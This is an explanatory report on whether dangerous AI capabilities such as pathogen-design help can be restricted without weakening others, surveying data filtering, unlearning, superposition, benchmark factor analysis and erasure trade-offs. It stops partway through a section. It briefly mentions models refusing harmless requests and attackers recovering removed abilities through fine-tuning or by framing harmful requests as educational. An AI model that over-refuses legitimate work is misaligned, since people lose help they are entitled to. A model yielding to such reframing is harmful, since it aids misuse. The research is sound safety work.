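# Whether some AI capabilities can be restricted without weakening the others

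## What it means to separate one capability from the rest

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire many abilities from a single training process. The same model can draft letters, find faults in software, summarise court rulings and answer questions about viruses. Developers want to offer most of these abilities to everyone but withhold a few, chiefly help with designing pathogens and breaking into computers. They can leave subjects out of the training text, alter the finished model, or block certain requests. How much these methods weaken the wanted abilities depends on how much the unwanted ones rely on the same knowledge and internal mechanisms.

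Vaccine research is the usual hard case. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that vaccine development needs virology, and that the same knowledge can help someone synthesise a pathogen. Such knowledge is called dual use because it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The question is whether a developer can withhold a model's help with the pathogen while keeping its help with the vaccine, and how much useful help is lost in doing so. At least one product has lost a lot. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model Fable 5 still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

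In this report, a capability is what a model can do when someone uses it as well as possible, which may differ from what the model is inclined or permitted to do. The target capability is the one a developer wants to lower. Neighbouring capabilities are those closest to it in subject, and general capabilities are everything else. Research papers usually call these three groups "forget", "adjacent" and "retain". Separability is how far a developer can lower the target without changing the others. The tax is the lost ability, extra computing, blocked harmless requests or delay that a restriction causes outside its target.

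### One level of ability, or many

On one simple view, a model has a single overall level of ability, and every skill rises and falls with it. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar view. It argues that an AI that has learned to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, and that it would be foolish to rely on a plan that assumes otherwise. The opposite view is that a model is a bundle of abilities that developers can strengthen or weaken one at a time. Forethought, a research organisation, leans towards this view in a note on international AI projects, which proposes holding back the risky capabilities and speeding up the helpful ones.

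Neither view is entirely right. A car's color makes no difference to driving it, but virology and contract law differ in many ways that matter, and a model that has never encountered an obscure fact cannot recite it, however well it reasons. But no ability is completely independent of the others, if only because a model has to understand a question before it can answer. Any two abilities are therefore only partly separable, and there is no reason to expect virology to be as separable from immunology as it is from poetry.

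### Three senses of separability

People make three different claims when they call capabilities separable, and they often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

Statistical separability is the degree to which scores on one capability vary independently of scores on the others across many models. If someone scores fifty models on virology and on everything else, and a model's general score predicts its virology score almost perfectly, statistical separability is low. But the scores may rise together because of the way companies build models, so the correlation doesn't show that removing virology would weaken the rest. Similarly, if a school adds teaching hours in every subject, marks in French and chemistry will rise together, even if a pupil could drop chemistry and still learn French. A low correlation doesn't show that a capability can be removed safely, either. If every model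 in the sample reads English equally well, reading English correlates with nothing, although a model that lost that ability would fail every test.

A capability is causally separable if reducing it leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. Only an experiment can establish this directly. Separability may also hold in only one direction. For example, a model might lose its ability in virology and keep its ability in chemistry, but a model without chemistry would probably do badly at virology.

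How easily one capability can be separated from another also depends on how the model was trained, not just on the two subjects. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with six small models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They call two areas of knowledge entangled when the two share internal structure in one network. All six models learned from English Wikipedia, but for a varying share of the training steps, the researchers steered what the model learned from biology articles into a small part of the network. This made biology more entangled with the rest in some models than in others. The researchers then applied three methods of unlearning, which change a finished model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge.

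For the same loss of biology, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter of the damage to other capabilities under two of the methods. Under the third, the gap was only 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped. The fourfold figures call for caution because one of those two methods did very little damage to begin with, and the steering may have changed more than entanglement. Still, the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. Two companies could therefore train on the same text and still differ in how cleanly they can remove biology from their models.

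A capability is practically separable if a developer can lower it with existing methods, on a budget the developer will accept, and if it stays low when people try to restore it. Causal separability in principle is not enough. Some set of changes to a network may well remove its knowledge of virology and nothing else, but a developer who cannot find those changes cannot use them.

### Facts, skills and inclinations

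Ability in virology has several parts. Part of it is knowing facts, such as the year in which someone first isolated a given virus, and a model may learn one from a handful of documents. Part of it is skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, which draws on practice across many subjects. There are also tendencies that affect whether a model uses its knowledge and skill, which researchers usually call propensities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the word for whether a system would use its capabilities in ways that undermine human control, and treats the capabilities separately.

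The distinction matters because a method that works on one kind of capability may fail on another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the training text, to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons and were slow to regain it. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models, after safety training, sometimes resisted manipulation less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the filters targeted different things. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes it. Rudeness and a readiness to comply with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from almost any text. This hypothesis fits both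 sets of results, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it on its own.

Skills are a harder case than facts. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, observe that programming skills break down differently from isolated facts when developers try to remove them. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering had removed the facts but not the skill of using them. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a capable model could rebuild removed knowledge by combining harmless facts and reasoning steps that the developer left in place. Designing a pathogen would take both facts and skills, so success at removing facts is only partial evidence that a developer can remove that ability.

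### Loss and effective compute

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions or decline requests, and attackers can use it to restore a removed ability.

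Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Average loss over a set of medical articles is a rough measure of a model's medical knowledge, with lower loss suggesting more knowledge.

A difference of 0.3 in loss is hard for most readers to interpret, so researchers convert it into effective compute, the amount of training compute an unrestricted model would need to reach the same loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, some on all the text and some with medical content filtered out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They plotted medical loss against compute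 for the unrestricted models, then used that line to find the compute that matched each restricted model's loss. The largest model trained with individual medical tokens removed did only as well on medical text as an unrestricted model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a 7,000-fold slowdown makes a model far less than 7,000 times worse. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute cut loss by a tenth, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 50%. Question-and-answer tests are therefore a useful check, and here they agreed with the loss measurements. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop on the subjects that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. Lost compute can also measure how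 much a removal method weakens the capabilities it is meant to keep. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) estimate that one method set back general knowledge by the equivalent of 5 to 6% of training compute, though they caution that loss may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks.

### A formal test, and what an average can miss

Proud and Fram turn the idea of a successful restriction into a pair of inequalities. Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model and θ for the weights after the restriction. The restriction succeeds if

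ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

and

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over every test format f and every recovery attempt a within a budget B.

ΔU is the damage to the abilities the developer wants to keep, and ε (epsilon) is the most damage the developer will tolerate. M_f is the model's score on the target in test format f, and τ (tau) is the highest score that still counts as safe. The recovery attempts include fine-tuning on examples of the target. Before scoring the model, Proud and Fram also round its weights to the number format the released model will use, because rounding can erase small changes.

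Either bound is trivial to meet alone. Setting all of a model's weights to zero satisfies the limit on the target, and leaving the model unchanged satisfies the limit on damage. Because the test uses the maximum, a model fails if it refuses to name a capital city but picks it correctly from a list, or if it relearns the answer from a few examples. The test includes the budget B because no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough compute could train a new model from scratch. A claim that some ability "has gone" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

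The formula doesn't specify what U includes, and that choice matters a lot. Suppose an exam has 1,000 four-option questions, so guessing earns 25%, and two restrictions lower virology performance equally.

| | Questions | Before | After restriction A | After restriction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (target) | 40 | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Other biology (neighbouring) | 60 | 80% | 78% | 50% |
| General knowledge | 900 | 80% | 79% | 81% |
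| Average of all but virology | 960 | 80% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

If the developer sets ε at two percentage points and applies it to the average, both restrictions pass and B looks slightly better, even though B has ruined the model for biologists. Other biology makes up only one sixteenth of the retained questions, so its 30-point drop lowers the average by less than two points, and a one-point gain in general knowledge offsets half of that. If the developer instead applies the limit to each row separately, A just passes and B fails badly.

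Shilov and colleagues found the same gain in general knowledge when they left biology articles out of a model's training text and kept the number of training steps the same. The filtered model ended with lower loss on general topics than the unfiltered model, because more of its training went to text on other subjects, but its loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was higher. Closely related subjects are also easy to leave unprotected. In the unlearning experiments of Wybitul and colleagues, the procedure used only biology text and general text, and subjects close to biology suffered more spillover damage than other subjects. For this reason, Rathi and Radford measured loss on biology papers separately, as what they call a canary for closely related abilities.

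### Where a restriction can act

Siddiqui and colleagues sort restrictions by whether they act on the data, the learning process or the system around the model. Controlling the data means choosing what the model learns from. This requires finding nearly all the text that produces the target capability, and a developer who discovers a gap afterwards may have to train again from the start. Controlling the learning process means changing the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse or by unlearning. This can work with an incomplete set of examples, but much of it suppresses an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can then restore the ability.

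System-level control restricts a model without changing its weights. Filters check requests and answers, and rules limit which tools the model may use. Some of these rules can give firm guarantees, since a block on access to a bank account can hold regardless of what the model outputs. The filters, however, are AI models that can make mistakes, and the checks add delay. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can also download them and run the model without any of these controls.

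A system-level restriction does not require capabilities to be causally separable inside the network. Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and differ in the safeguards around it. The difficulty is instead in separating legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that much advanced use is dual use, with the same queries coming from legitimate researchers and from attackers. A filter with access only to the text of a query cannot distinguish between them, so it has to block both or allow both.

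Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should be a goal of its own, distinct from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be inappropriate elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. They define capability control as setting hard limits that hold in every context, for example on detailed guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, makes the related point that an obedient model can be dangerous simply because it helps a malicious user.

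The distinction is useful, but the hard limit works best in the paper's extreme example, a ban on instructions for making deadlier pathogens, which few people would oppose. Vaccine researchers and attackers need the same answers about the underlying virology, so a rule that ignores context must either refuse the researchers or help the attackers. The paper also conjectures that capability control accounts for most of what people call the alignment tax, the loss of performance that comes with safety training. As support, it cites models that refuse harmless requests. Such refusals show that guardrails make models less useful, but they don't measure how much performance is lost to the rest of alignment training, so the claim that capability control accounts for most of the loss remains a guess.

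Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate control, since it would decline to misuse what it knows. They reply that alignment can fail, and that a firm limit provides a backstop when it does. The second is that knowledge in large models is so spread out and interconnected that nobody can remove a hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability harder to recover is still worthwhile because most realistic attackers have limited resources. Since this reply doesn't depend on certain removal, two quantities remain to be measured, namely how much effort an attacker needs to recover the ability and how much the restriction weakens the model for everyone else.

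## Theoretical reasons to expect shared or separate capabilities

A network's training, not its designers, determines how it arranges what it learns, so theorists have asked which arrangements training is likely to produce. Arguments that different capabilities will use separate parts of the network draw on general ideas about complex systems and on how models improve as they grow, while arguments that they will share parts start from the network's limited capacity.

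### Nearly separate parts

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the components inside each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, divided by thick walls into rooms and by thin partitions into cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences even out within each room in hours and between rooms in days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by their average temperatures.

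Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever either is interrupted, the unfinished assembly falls apart. One builds each watch in a single run, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. Simon concluded that evolution mostly produces systems made of stable sub-units because only those have had time to evolve.

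Concluding that capabilities are separable requires three further premises: that training also builds complex abilities out of simpler stable units, that these units affect each other only weakly, and that they correspond to the capabilities someone might want to remove.

The watchmaker story gives little support to the first premise, since an interrupted training run loses almost nothing. Simon's example of a safe fits better. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion blind attempts to open, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Similarly, a newly learned skill can lower the training loss on its own. This is a reason to expect a network to learn skills separately, though it could still store them together.

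Simon was careful about the second premise, calling near-decomposability a strong property that very few conceivable systems have, although it is common in nature. He noted an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. Reading comprehension is probably linked to most other capabilities of a language model in the same way. Nothing in his argument supports the third premise. A network's natural units might be skills such as grammar and arithmetic, with virology spread over dozens of them.

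### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a neural network's abilities are made up of indivisible modules called quanta, each of which retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. The model assumes that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th most useful quantum helping on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is positive.

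They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities often appear suddenly. Suppose the loss on an example is b if the network lacks the quantum it needs, and a if the network has it. A network with the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a on every example that needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of those later quanta gives

L_n ≈ a + c·n^(−α),

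where c is a constant. Each quantum arrives in a jump, and many small jumps average out to a smooth curve.

In this model, a skill can be removed without weakening the others. Deleting the k-th quantum raises average loss by (b − a) times its frequency and changes nothing on examples that don't use it. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind, with 500 subtasks that each ask whether three particular bits add up to an odd or even number. With their α of 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the hundredth about one in 1,800. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while overall loss fell smoothly. The researchers didn't try deleting a subtask after the networks had learned it.

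The model also suggests that data filtering could work even with an imperfect filter. It assumes that a network learns a quantum only if the training set has some minimum number of examples that use it, so the few documents a filter misses might not be enough to teach the quantum. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same assumption to explain why repeating a fixed body of text doesn't teach a network new rare skills.

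Real language is messier than the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across the Pythia family of language models and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. If quanta exist, most predictions therefore draw on several of them. A sentence about viral replication might need grammar, general biology and some virology. Deleting the virology would not affect other subjects, but the model would keep whatever accuracy on that sentence it gets from grammar and general biology.

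"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" sorted 10,000 tokens by which weights the smallest Pythia model seemed to use in predicting them. Many of the groups had a recognizable pattern, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the paper's theory but only weakly supports it.

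Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but concede that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism. For restrictions, the independence assumption matters more than the assumption that quanta are discrete, which Michaud and colleagues name as probably their riskiest. If a model builds one skill on top of another, removing the lower one damages both.

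*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which some skills start to improve only when others are nearly learned. But the order in which skills are learned doesn't by itself show that one depends on another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that domino effects can arise because one task is a component of the next, or merely because some tasks are more common. Removing the earlier skill would impair the later one only in the first case.

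### More features than dimensions

A skill would be easier to remove if it had its own place in the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that networks can instead store things in overlapping places. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Networks often represent a feature, meaning a property of the input such as whether it mentions a dog, as a direction in that space. If two directions are perpendicular, the network can change one feature without disturbing the other. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions has to let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

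Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength looks like its neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together.

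If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of inputs, both appear in only one input in 10,000. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) makes this point in general form. The estimate doesn't hold for related subjects such as viruses and immunity, because texts about viruses often mention immunity.

The pentagon also shows that when features overlap, removing one can damage the others, depending on the method. Flattening the plane along one feature's direction deletes that feature, but it also leaves the other four arrows on a single line, two pointing each way, and the network can't reliably tell apart the two on the same side. If the network is instead stopped from writing the feature in the first place, the other four stay where they were, with less interference than before.

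It is hard to find a way to remove one capability from a language model without damaging others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a trained network's features are usually unknown and have to be estimated. The same weights also help produce many features. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that an update aimed at one person or thing therefore shifts the representations of others that share its directions. Training might reduce the problem. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies how lowering the interference between features makes it easier to change one of them in isolation.

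A network's limited size is also a reason to expect shared capabilities. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, if each skill, or quantum, takes up C weights, a network with N weights can hold about N/C of them. A network that kept separate copies of long division for chemistry, accounting and physics would have room for two fewer other skills, and would predict text less well. Training should therefore favor one copy that all three subjects use, so skills could be perfectly discrete and still not divide along subject lines. The pressure to share is strongest for widely useful skills and weakest for isolated facts, since a fact about one obscure virus has few other uses.

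### Why human abilities correlate

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about the related question of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. The rival explanations imply different things about what would happen if someone lost one ability.

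Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single cause, g, lies behind all the scores. Each score is then a mixture of general ability and something specific to the test:

score = λ·g + s,

where λ (lambda) is how heavily the test draws on g. Removing s lowers one score and costs nothing elsewhere. But the part that comes from g remains, and the only way to lower that part is to lower everything. If models worked like this, a restriction would be free down to some floor and ruinous below it.

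Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations can arise without any general cause. In his account, each test uses a large sample from a common pool of small elements. Suppose the pool has 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 400. Any two tests share about 160 elements, and their scores correlate at about 0.4. Deleting all the elements used by one test, the target, would remove about 40% of the other's. Deleting only the 240 unshared elements would spare the other test but leave the target with 40% of its elements. With ten other tests to protect, the target would have only two or three elements that no other test used. The elements used in real subjects aren't a random sample. Virology presumably shares far more with immunology than with poetry, so most of the damage from removing it should fall on immunology.

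Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and help each other grow, as a larger vocabulary helps with reading and reading enlarges vocabulary. At the end of growth, each ability equals its own limit plus a contribution from the others:

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij·x_j.

Here K_i is the limit that ability i would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. If two abilities have limits of 10 and each adds a fifth of its level to the other, both reach 12.5. If one never develops, the other stops at 10. On this account, the timing of a restriction matters. Leaving a subject out of pretraining would hold back related abilities, while removing it from a finished model, whose weights no longer change, might not affect them.

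All three accounts can produce the same correlations, so only experiments that remove an ability can decide between them.

### A lower limit on damage, for image models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) states the argument from overlap as an inequality. The paper studies methods for making a text-to-image model forget one concept, such as horses, while keeping its ability to draw donkeys. These methods tend to fail in one of two ways. Some models stop drawing horses on request but still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack". Others also lose the ability to draw donkeys.

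The inequality relates three quantities:

- Entanglement, written κ (kappa), concerns activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces while the model works on a prompt. All the activations that lead to a picture of a horse form a region. After a slight widening of every concept's region, κ is the share of the horse region's volume that other concepts also occupy. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Erasure is measured by ε, the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce a horse. Full erasure means ε = 0. (This is a different ε from the damage limit in Proud and Fram's test.)
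- Damage, written γ (gamma), is how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average.

If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability of a horse can change by at most L·d, where L is a constant.

Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with certainty. Afterwards it does so with probability ε at most. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Part of the horse region also serves other concepts, and prompts about those concepts that land in the shared part move just as far. If at least a share κ of all the prompts about other concepts land there, the average movement obeys

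γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

With κ = 0.2 and L = 1, full erasure causes damage of at least 0.2, and half erasure (ε = 0.5) causes at least 0.1. Raising κ to 0.8 raises the minimum damage from full erasure to 0.8. Whenever κ is above zero, any edit that meets the conditions and achieves full erasure causes some damage.

The argument is most open to challenge on those conditions. The limit L has to hold between the original model and the edited one, but Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing different prompts in the original model. The edit also has to work by changing activations at the chosen layer. Six methods they measured did so, but a filter that blocks finished pictures of horses doesn't change those activations, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

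The condition about where prompts land is the weakest. κ is the fraction of the horse region that is shared with other concepts, but the proof depends on the fraction of all prompts about other concepts that land in the shared part. If horses overlap only with ponies, and ponies are one of fifty other concepts, at most 2% of those prompts can land there, even if κ is 0.8. The inequality is therefore more believable for closely related concepts than for everything a model can draw.

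Damage here also means movement, which can happen without any loss of ability. An activation for a donkey prompt can move by 0.2 and still produce a donkey, because L sets only a maximum on how much the output changes.

Wang and colleagues compared the inequality with the results of thirteen erasure methods on the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4. The targets were dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, with estimated κ from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs. No method averaged more than 90% erasure while keeping more than 80% of its performance on neighbouring concepts. Four of the methods show the range:

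| Method | Direct prompts that no longer show the target | Indirect prompts that still do | Performance kept on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

There is clearly a trade-off, but its size depends heavily on the method. SLD erased the target concept at least as well as STEREO and preserved three times as much of the neighbouring concepts, so overlap between concepts can't have made most of STEREO's damage unavoidable. Other methods might reduce the damage further.

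The evidence that damage grows with κ is mixed. STEREO kept 32% of the neighbours of castles but only 2% of the neighbours of dogs. When Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more targets, the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Estimates of κ also vary with the step of image generation at which it is measured. For castles, it was 0.27 halfway through generation and 0.77 at an earlier step.

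Applying the inequality to language models would require further conditions. The test for whether an answer shows the target capability would have to be as clear as the test for whether a picture contains a horse. Small changes in activations would have to cause small changes in output, but a language model writes one token at a time, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer. Prompts about related subjects would have to produce activations in the shared region often enough, and the restriction would have to work by shifting the activations in that region.

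*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an inequality that limits how local an edit to a language model's facts can be. The derivation assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, and the paper says the limit may not apply to models trained to keep their features apart. Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement in small language models and found results in the direction the inequality predicts, but they didn't test it directly.

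### What counts as removal

So far, removal has meant a drop in some score or probability. A stricter standard compares the altered model with one that never had the ability. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this standard in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, so the result should match a model trained on the rest of the data. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behavior, so the result should match a model trained without any example of it. If a developer untrains two pictures of circles from a dataset full of circles, the model will and should still recognize circles, because a model trained on the remaining pictures would too.

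Unlearning is judged against a model that never learned the ability. This comparison makes sense only if a definite set of training examples produced the ability. We can imagine listing the examples that teach facts about one virus. Triantafillou and colleagues note that more general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from many different examples, with no natural way to list them. The same is probably true of much that an attacker would want from a language model, such as planning a long task, working out why something failed or reading unfamiliar code. For these abilities, the only obvious comparison is a model that learned very little of anything.

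Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematics problems without permission and later has to delete the effect. Training on these problems may have improved the model's mathematical reasoning in general. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability, meaning one that extends beyond the examples that produced it. A model that only refuses the original problems still has this capability. If a model retrained without the data would lack it, true deletion has to remove it, however useful it is.

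They add that the boundary of a dangerous ability is a matter of policy. Forgetting how to make a bomb could mean losing step-by-step instructions or losing a good deal of chemistry.

A developer can reply that this matters little, because the aim is to stop a model from helping to make a pathogen, and a large enough fall in performance achieves that regardless of what a hypothetical retrained model would do. Proud and Fram's test takes this approach, setting a highest safe score and a limit on recovery attempts. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding answers is often enough when the goal is to control what a model outputs, but not when the ability must stay suppressed after someone rephrases the question or trains the model further. The entanglement inequality is also less of an obstacle if a partial reduction is enough, since partial erasure forces less damage to other capabilities.

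How far a restriction must reduce a model's success rate depends on the task. Suppose it cuts the chance of a useful answer from 100% to 50%. An attacker who can recognise a good answer, and whose attempts are independent, still has a 99.9% chance of getting one within ten tries. Now suppose the task has ten steps and the attacker can't tell until the end whether a step went wrong. Cutting success at each step from 90% to 50% reduces the chance of completing the task in one attempt from 35% to 0.1%. A developer who relies on a large enough drop therefore has to measure it on the whole task, with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

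## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Several groups have studied AI models the way psychologists study people, by comparing scores across tests. They found that a model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) usually does well on others, which looks discouraging for a developer who wants to withhold a single ability. Psychologists rely on test scores partly because they can't remove an ability from a person to see what else disappears. Researchers can try this with a model, but the experiments take time and require access to the weights, so these groups used benchmark scores, which are public and plentiful.

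### How a table of scores becomes a factor

The methods start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every column a variance of 1. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means a model's score on one test completely determines its score on the other, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other.

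Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, and r isn't negative, the first component accounts for

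(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

of the total variance. For four tests that correlate at 0.8, that is 85%. For four tests that don't correlate at all, it is 25%, because four equal components divide the total between them.

Researchers use parallel analysis to allow for the larger values that small samples produce by chance. They shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real correlation, then redo the calculation, and they repeat both steps thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all its counterparts from the shuffled tables.

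Factor analysis extends Spearman's equation from one shared factor to several, and estimates the factors that best reproduce the correlations. When the factors are independent, a test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. A factor with a loading of 0.8 on a test therefore explains 64% of that test's variance. A factor with substantial loadings on every test is a general factor. Both methods describe differences between models, so the factors don't describe a single model on its own.

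### One factor, two or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The factors also correlated with each other. The correlation was 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, but only 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling, with an error range that included zero.

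Larger models tended to do better on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, was associated with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, one kind of training can improve one broad ability and weaken another. But only eight of the 29 models had this tuning, and they came from three companies whose models differed from the rest in other ways. The three-factor statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models. However, a second method that works better with small samples produced much the same three groups of tasks.

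In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found a simpler pattern in a much larger sample, 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with a general factor above those four didn't produce a usable solution. The one that fitted had a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac caution that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the twelve came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

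Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a more varied set of 17 benchmarks. It calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests, not the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give 15 benchmarks and list the last two figures the other way round, probably by mistake.) So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

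This agreement led Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation jointly estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

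Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what the single number misses. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most to it. A second component was borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on two tests of vision and one of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The first component's share of the variance is probably an overestimate, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models, which tends to make data look more regular than it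 is.

### Why the scores rise together

Like a pupil's marks in French and chemistry, two abilities that correlate at 0.9 may simply have a cause in common. Suppose that each model's scores in virology and law are

virology = S + v

law = S + w.

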